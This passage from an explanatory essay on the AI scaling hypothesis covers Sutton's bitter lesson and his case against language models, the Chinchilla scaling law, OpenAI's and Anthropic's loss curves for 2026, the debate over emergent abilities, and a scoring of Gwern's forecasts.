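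Some of the best evidence for Brooks comes from physics. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in lattice field theory (which simulates particles on a grid) are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become manageable once researchers build in the right symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and suggested that the bitter lesson applies mostly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Language is one such area, which may be why scaling worked so well there. A laboratory choosing a physics project should be more careful about following Sutton's advice.

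Gwern's charge doesn't fit Brooks either. He published dated predictions about AI and self-driving cars on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since.

### Sutton's case against language models

Many people in AI cite the bitter lesson as a reason to scale up language models. Sutton himself thinks language models may become another example of the mistake he was warning about, and he explained why in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*.

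Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. An agent has a goal, which makes some actions better than others, and it can check its beliefs against the results of its actions and adjust. A language model in conversation has no such check, and its parameters don't change when the user's reply is unexpected. Sutton doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because it has no effect on the world. He grants that language models are a way to use massive computation, but they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and that knowledge is limited to what is on the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

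Patel replied that the two approaches complement each other. Imitating people gives a model a reasonable first guess at how to solve a problem, so it succeeds some of the time, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. Models trained this way had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning than to learning about the physical world. He also repeated his essay's point that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice.

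Patel's argument is stronger here, at least for work that a computer can check. During reinforcement learning, a model can write a program, run it, see whether it passes the tests and get a reward, which counts as experience in Sutton's sense. Sutton's point about continual learning is harder to answer, because a released model's parameters stay fixed however many people it talks to.

Sutton has kept to this position in 2026. When he lectured at MIT on 13 May about his own route to superintelligence, The Tech (2026) introduced him as a critic who has called large-scale pretraining a "dead end" for that purpose, while granting that it made breakthroughs like ChatGPT possible. In the Sequoia Capital interview he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson: positive because they took in the whole internet with a general method, and negative because the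 internet is finite. He also dismissed synthetic data, which developers generate by computer to supplement human text, as "a big mistake". The world is far more complicated than any program that imitates it. His co-founder Khurram Javed added that engineers have to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise is still the bottleneck. This is very close to what Brooks said against Sutton in 2019. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation and done well, and Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators. (Sutton and Javed have a stake in the answer, since their company, Oak Lab, is building agents that learn continually.)

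Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, has reached a similar conclusion in a different way. According to Brown University (2026), he sees the language-model approach as essentially a dead end and wants systems that learn from video, audio and other data to predict the results of an action. Marcus says LeCun was among those who ridiculed *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

None of this is an argument against scale itself. Sutton wants agents that use as much computation as they can get. Gwern's hypothesis is about simple networks that learn from "diverse experiences", and text is only one kind of experience.

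### What "scale" meant in 2022

The slogan "scale is all you need" obscures this distinction, and much of the 2022 quarrel over it was about what "scale" meant. That May, DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that the game was over and that it was all about scale now. His list of remaining work included bigger models, but also safety, efficiency, better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. He thought philosophising about symbols was unnecessary, because large networks could create and use symbols themselves. Gato itself was small, with about 1.2 billion parameters, less than 1% as many as GPT-3.

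Marcus replied in his newsletter that this was "alt intelligence", an attempt to get intelligence out of enormous amounts of data without understanding how minds work. He used "scaling" to mean adding data and compute to existing designs. Since the two meant different things by the word, both could be right. Better memory and new kinds of data might lead to general intelligence even if enlarging Gato never would. Their real disagreement was about whether people have to build in the machinery for handling symbols.

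Gwern's essay is closer to de Freitas's view than to the slogan. Gwern calls GPT "Not the whole picture, but a big part", and borrows LeCun's analogy of intelligence as a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He also imagines a much larger network, trained on video and robotics as well as text, as the backbone of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks. But the strong scaling hypothesis, which needs only one scalable architecture, comes close to the slogan, so readers who took the slogan from Gwern had some basis for it.

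Gwern has since proposed changing how models are trained. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024, last revised June 2026) describes current models as "smart in such stupid ways", whereas brains are stupid in smart ways. It proposes training networks with trillions of parameters on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets, for relatively few steps. Each step would change the parameters by much more than usual, in the hope of moving the network away from the solutions it would normally settle into and towards one that generalises as people do. The network would memorise little and perform badly until near the end of training.

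This idea keeps the enormous network but not the enormous dataset, and it takes account of Brooks's complaint that people learn from far fewer examples. It is in tension with the essay's advice to judge a method by how it improves with scale, because a laboratory might well abandon such a network after seeing it perform badly for most of its training. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" to be right but of the highest importance, and suggests testing it first on arithmetic and small images.

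### Expert opinion in 2025

A March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scholarly society, included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Gwern's complaint applies to this figure, because it comes with no date or task that would prove the majority wrong. "Current approaches" is also as vague as "scale", so someone who expected success from language models with much more reinforcement learning could have answered either way.

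Ilya Sutskever's change of emphasis is harder for advocates to dismiss. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and Gwern had named him as one of the few early believers in scaling. The essay quotes him as saying that the ideas already existed but people had lacked the conviction that they would work with enough data and compute. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that another age of research was beginning. He thought that making models 100 times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. He still thought scaling had been the right thing to work on for about five years. Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has much less money than OpenAI, so he has a commercial reason to hope that ideas matter more than compute.

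## How the predictions have fared since 2020

Advocates and sceptics disagreed about whether loss would keep falling with scale, whether models would gain new abilities as it did, and whether a laboratory that bet on scale would choose better research than one that didn't. Six years of results bear on all three questions, but OpenAI and its rivals publish much less about their models than they did in 2020. Outsiders often have to judge from release dates and benchmark scores without knowing how much compute went into the models.

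### Chinchilla and the corrected scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models. Under their advice, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021, had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3.

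Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), also at DeepMind, showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took nearly the same compute as Gopher, about 5.9 × 10²³ operations against 5.0 × 10²³, assuming six operations per parameter per token. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60.0%.

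Their fitted formula shows why:

*L* = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. For Gopher these are 0.05 and 0.25, and for Chinchilla 0.08 and 0.16. Making Gopher larger could therefore lower its loss by at most 0.05. As nostalgebraist pointed out in *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022), even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's amount of text would do no better than Chinchilla. The first term, 1.69, is an estimate of the loss that no model can get below. It is close to the 1.7 at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their laws to break down, but the two teams used different text and different tokens, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

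Researchers still disagree about what went wrong with Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step and which developers normally lower during training. Kaplan and colleagues had set it for long runs and used losses from partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs, which made short runs look worse than they should. Pearce and Song (2024) blamed the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, which matters most in small models. Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the original law and then turned it into Chinchilla's by correcting three other details, including training settings that suited some model sizes better than others. They found that the learning-rate explanation wasn't essential. In 2026 Diogo Almeida, who had worked at OpenAI, attributed the original law to a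 bug. A bug may well have contributed, but Porian and colleagues have the best evidence because they both reproduced the error and corrected it.

Chinchilla undermined the 2020 expectation that models would grow from one trillion parameters to ten trillion and then a hundred trillion. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a hundred trillion parameters would need two quadrillion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text. The claim that loss falls predictably with compute still held, and OpenAI soon gave it a harder test. For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began.

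### The steep fall of 2026

The next public evidence was a set of loss figures, measured on OpenAI's own code, that Pachocki released in November 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. The decline was uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. The steep fall began with GPT-5.3.

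Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The first slope adds up to about 0.07 over roughly three years, less than the 0.08 step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so OpenAI's pretraining barely improved by this measure over that period. The size of the change in slope depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times.

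None of these numbers can be compared with Gwern's, because GPT-3's loss of 1.73 was for general text, and code is easier to predict. We therefore can't conclude that OpenAI's models have reached a loss below the 0.86 that Gwern guessed for a human.

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the fall is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Recent models may train on more code, which would improve their results on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this on 19 models whose parameters are public, and found that losses on code, web text and other writing correlated strongly. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but it did so between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, too early to produce a fall in 2026. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and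 an uncorrected graph would hide some of the progress in the flat years.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that the company was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied its accumulated research and then used the computers it had been unable to put to use before. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat but does not insist that it is true.

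Anthropic's figures fit gw's account fairly well. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that labs rarely share this kind of data. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies used different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

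Neither curve directly tests the scaling law, because the law relates loss to compute, while the graphs plot loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would like to see the OpenAI graph redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that graph, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from more compute and how much from better methods. The sceptics who saw a plateau in 2024 and 2025 were right about OpenAI's pretraining, but the plateau was poor evidence that scaling had stopped working, because a company that fails to scale up should expect a flat curve.

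### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Gwern expected abilities to appear suddenly as loss fell smoothly, and for a while the evidence looked strong. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. One task was to judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, but PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute, scored above chance.

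Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and only a perfect answer counts. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95%, 77%. The model has improved steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On BIG-Bench, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jumps became smooth curves.

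This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because someone who wants a sum done correctly has no use for four correct digits out of five. There is also some evidence of real thresholds. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models of three different sizes all stayed at chance on several tests until their loss fell to about 2.2. Smoother scoring did not remove the threshold. This is close to Gwern's idea that particular abilities appear at particular losses.

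Abilities have been harder to forecast than loss. Besides GPT-4's loss, OpenAI forecast how often the model would solve some programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute, and was mostly right. But the company already knew which ability it wanted to forecast, and its smaller models could sometimes solve the problems. Nobody in 2020 drew up a list of abilities with the loss at which each would appear. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's reaction to the OpenAI graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, where a model is on average as uncertain as someone predicting a coin toss, but overfeed.news's summary of his forecast doesn't include any examples.

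### Reasoning and the mathematics of 2026

According to overfeed.news, groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.)

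These results are hard to reconcile with the sceptics' expectations. Marcus had suggested that larger models were already faltering on reasoning, and nostalgebraist had expected larger models to be banal and to make the same mistakes less often. A long proof fails if one step is wrong, so janus's point about small gains in reliability has held up better than either view.

OpenAI's work doesn't test Marcus's narrower claim that scaling pretrained models alone won't produce general intelligence, because OpenAI did much more than enlarge a text predictor. He could also fairly point out that a proof checker is a symbolic program, the kind he wanted to combine with neural networks. Sutton had already set mathematics aside as a special case, so the proofs don't test his view about learning from the physical world.

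### How much came from post-training

A base model's loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores as 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI itself lists o3 at 147 and GPT-5.2 Pro at 155, so the scores of OpenAI's models kept rising while their pretraining loss stayed almost flat.

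Ivanov tried to measure the share of progress that comes from outside pretraining. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts each one's score on the index from its base model's loss and its release date. If two models have the same loss but one came out a year later, the formula predicts that the later one will score 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress happened at fixed loss, though the uncertainty range is wide (35% to 75%).

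Ivanov isn't sure the estimate applies to closed models. Some open developers also train on the outputs of better closed models, which would show up here as progress at fixed loss. On the other hand, the sample contains only reasoning models, so it misses the original jump from GPT-4o to models like o3.

The puzzle was reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss suddenly fell faster but neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed a matching break. Techkoll reports that on 5 December the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed that models also differ in how well they use a long output. A model that can work through a problem over many thousands of tokens will score higher even if its base model predicts text no better. OpenAI's progress may have come first from longer reasoning and then from pretraining, in which case the indices would have risen steadily throughout.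 This is a hypothesis, in a note that METR has reviewed less than its usual reports.

Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around when reasoning models arrived, on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that both companies sped up when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

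Brown and colleagues therefore have a good claim to the best forecast of 2020. They expected pure prediction to run into limits and recommended adding reinforcement learning. The result also fits Sutton's argument, since reinforcement learning is a general method that can use huge amounts of compute. It fits less well with the view that falling loss fully explains progress.

### Scoring Gwern's forecasts

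Gwern made few checkable forecasts in the 2020 essay. Gwern expected that GPT-3 would not start an arms race, and later acknowledged being wrong. Gwern also guessed that models would solve tests like WinoGrande by the time they reached ten trillion parameters, which was about right in direction. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, compared with about 94% for people, but OpenAI has never said how many parameters the model has.

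Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022) contains more forecasts to check. It tried to predict the next two years, and Gwern has since added notes on how some of the forecasts turned out.

| Forecast of May 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | Wrong |
| The number of parameters in dense models (which use all of them for every token) will peak with PaLM's 540 billion | Apparently right: Meta's Llama 3.1, a very large dense model of 2024, had 405 billion |
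| Video generation will be the next problem to fall | Right: OpenAI showed its video model Sora in February 2024 |
| Neural networks will displace older methods on spreadsheet-like data | "Largely true" according to Gwern, though specialists in the older methods deny it |
| The largest vision models will resist adversarial examples (images altered to fool them) without special defences | Unproven: researchers abandoned the question |
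| Models will learn continually if developers simply keep training them | Supported by research, according to Gwern, but not yet used in practice |
| Automated theorem proving may be close to a breakthrough | Right, though offered only as a "perhaps" |

Gwern calls the forecast about cautious companies "the most important wrong prediction". ChatGPT's popularity in November 2022 panicked Google and others into releasing their own models, and Gwern argues that nobody could have foreseen it. That may be true. The mistake was about companies and the public, and the technical forecasts did better. One that isn't in the table did very well. Gwern wrote that techniques which let a model reason in writing, and then train on its own best answers, were producing striking gains and had much more room to improve. Reasoning models are built on roughly this idea.

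Gwern's forecast that self-driving cars would make no major progress clearly failed, and Gwern left no note on it. Gwern argued that companies like Waymo were too risk-averse and too attached to their existing systems to use the new models. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. The forecast covered only the years to 2024, but Gwern's reasons would have applied for longer.

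### Choosing between methods that use compute

The rule for research bets did worst on automated architecture search, in which a program designs neural networks by training many candidates and keeping the best. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 of them for a 2016 paper. The method was a very attractive bet on Sutton's principles because it replaced human designers with search and could use as much compute as anyone had. Gwern was "very interested" in it for that reason, but by 2022 had concluded that it was a waste of compute compared with training a bigger standard model. Sutton gives no way to choose between two methods that can both use large amounts of compute.

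Gwern was also tempted by networks with no attention mechanism, on the theory that differences in architecture disappear at scale, so one might as well use the simplest design. These networks have turned out "distinctly inferior", according to a later note, and nobody uses them in practice.

Some differences in architecture matter more at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The main innovations, which they tested in small models, and others from the literature accounted for less than a factor of 100. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. The advantage of that change grows with compute, so it barely shows up in small experiments.

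Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a similar problem in their results. They combined training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3 took. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better models only 3.7 times. But they warn against concluding that the work on models mattered less, because much of it was meant to stop large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, problems that never arise in small runs. Careful data filtering may also help small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text.

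This supports Gwern's advice to judge a method by how it improves with scale, but it also makes the advice expensive to follow. A laboratory can fit a trend to small runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but the trend can mislead. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted trends to small runs in 2020, and their results led the field to train models that were too big for their compute budgets.
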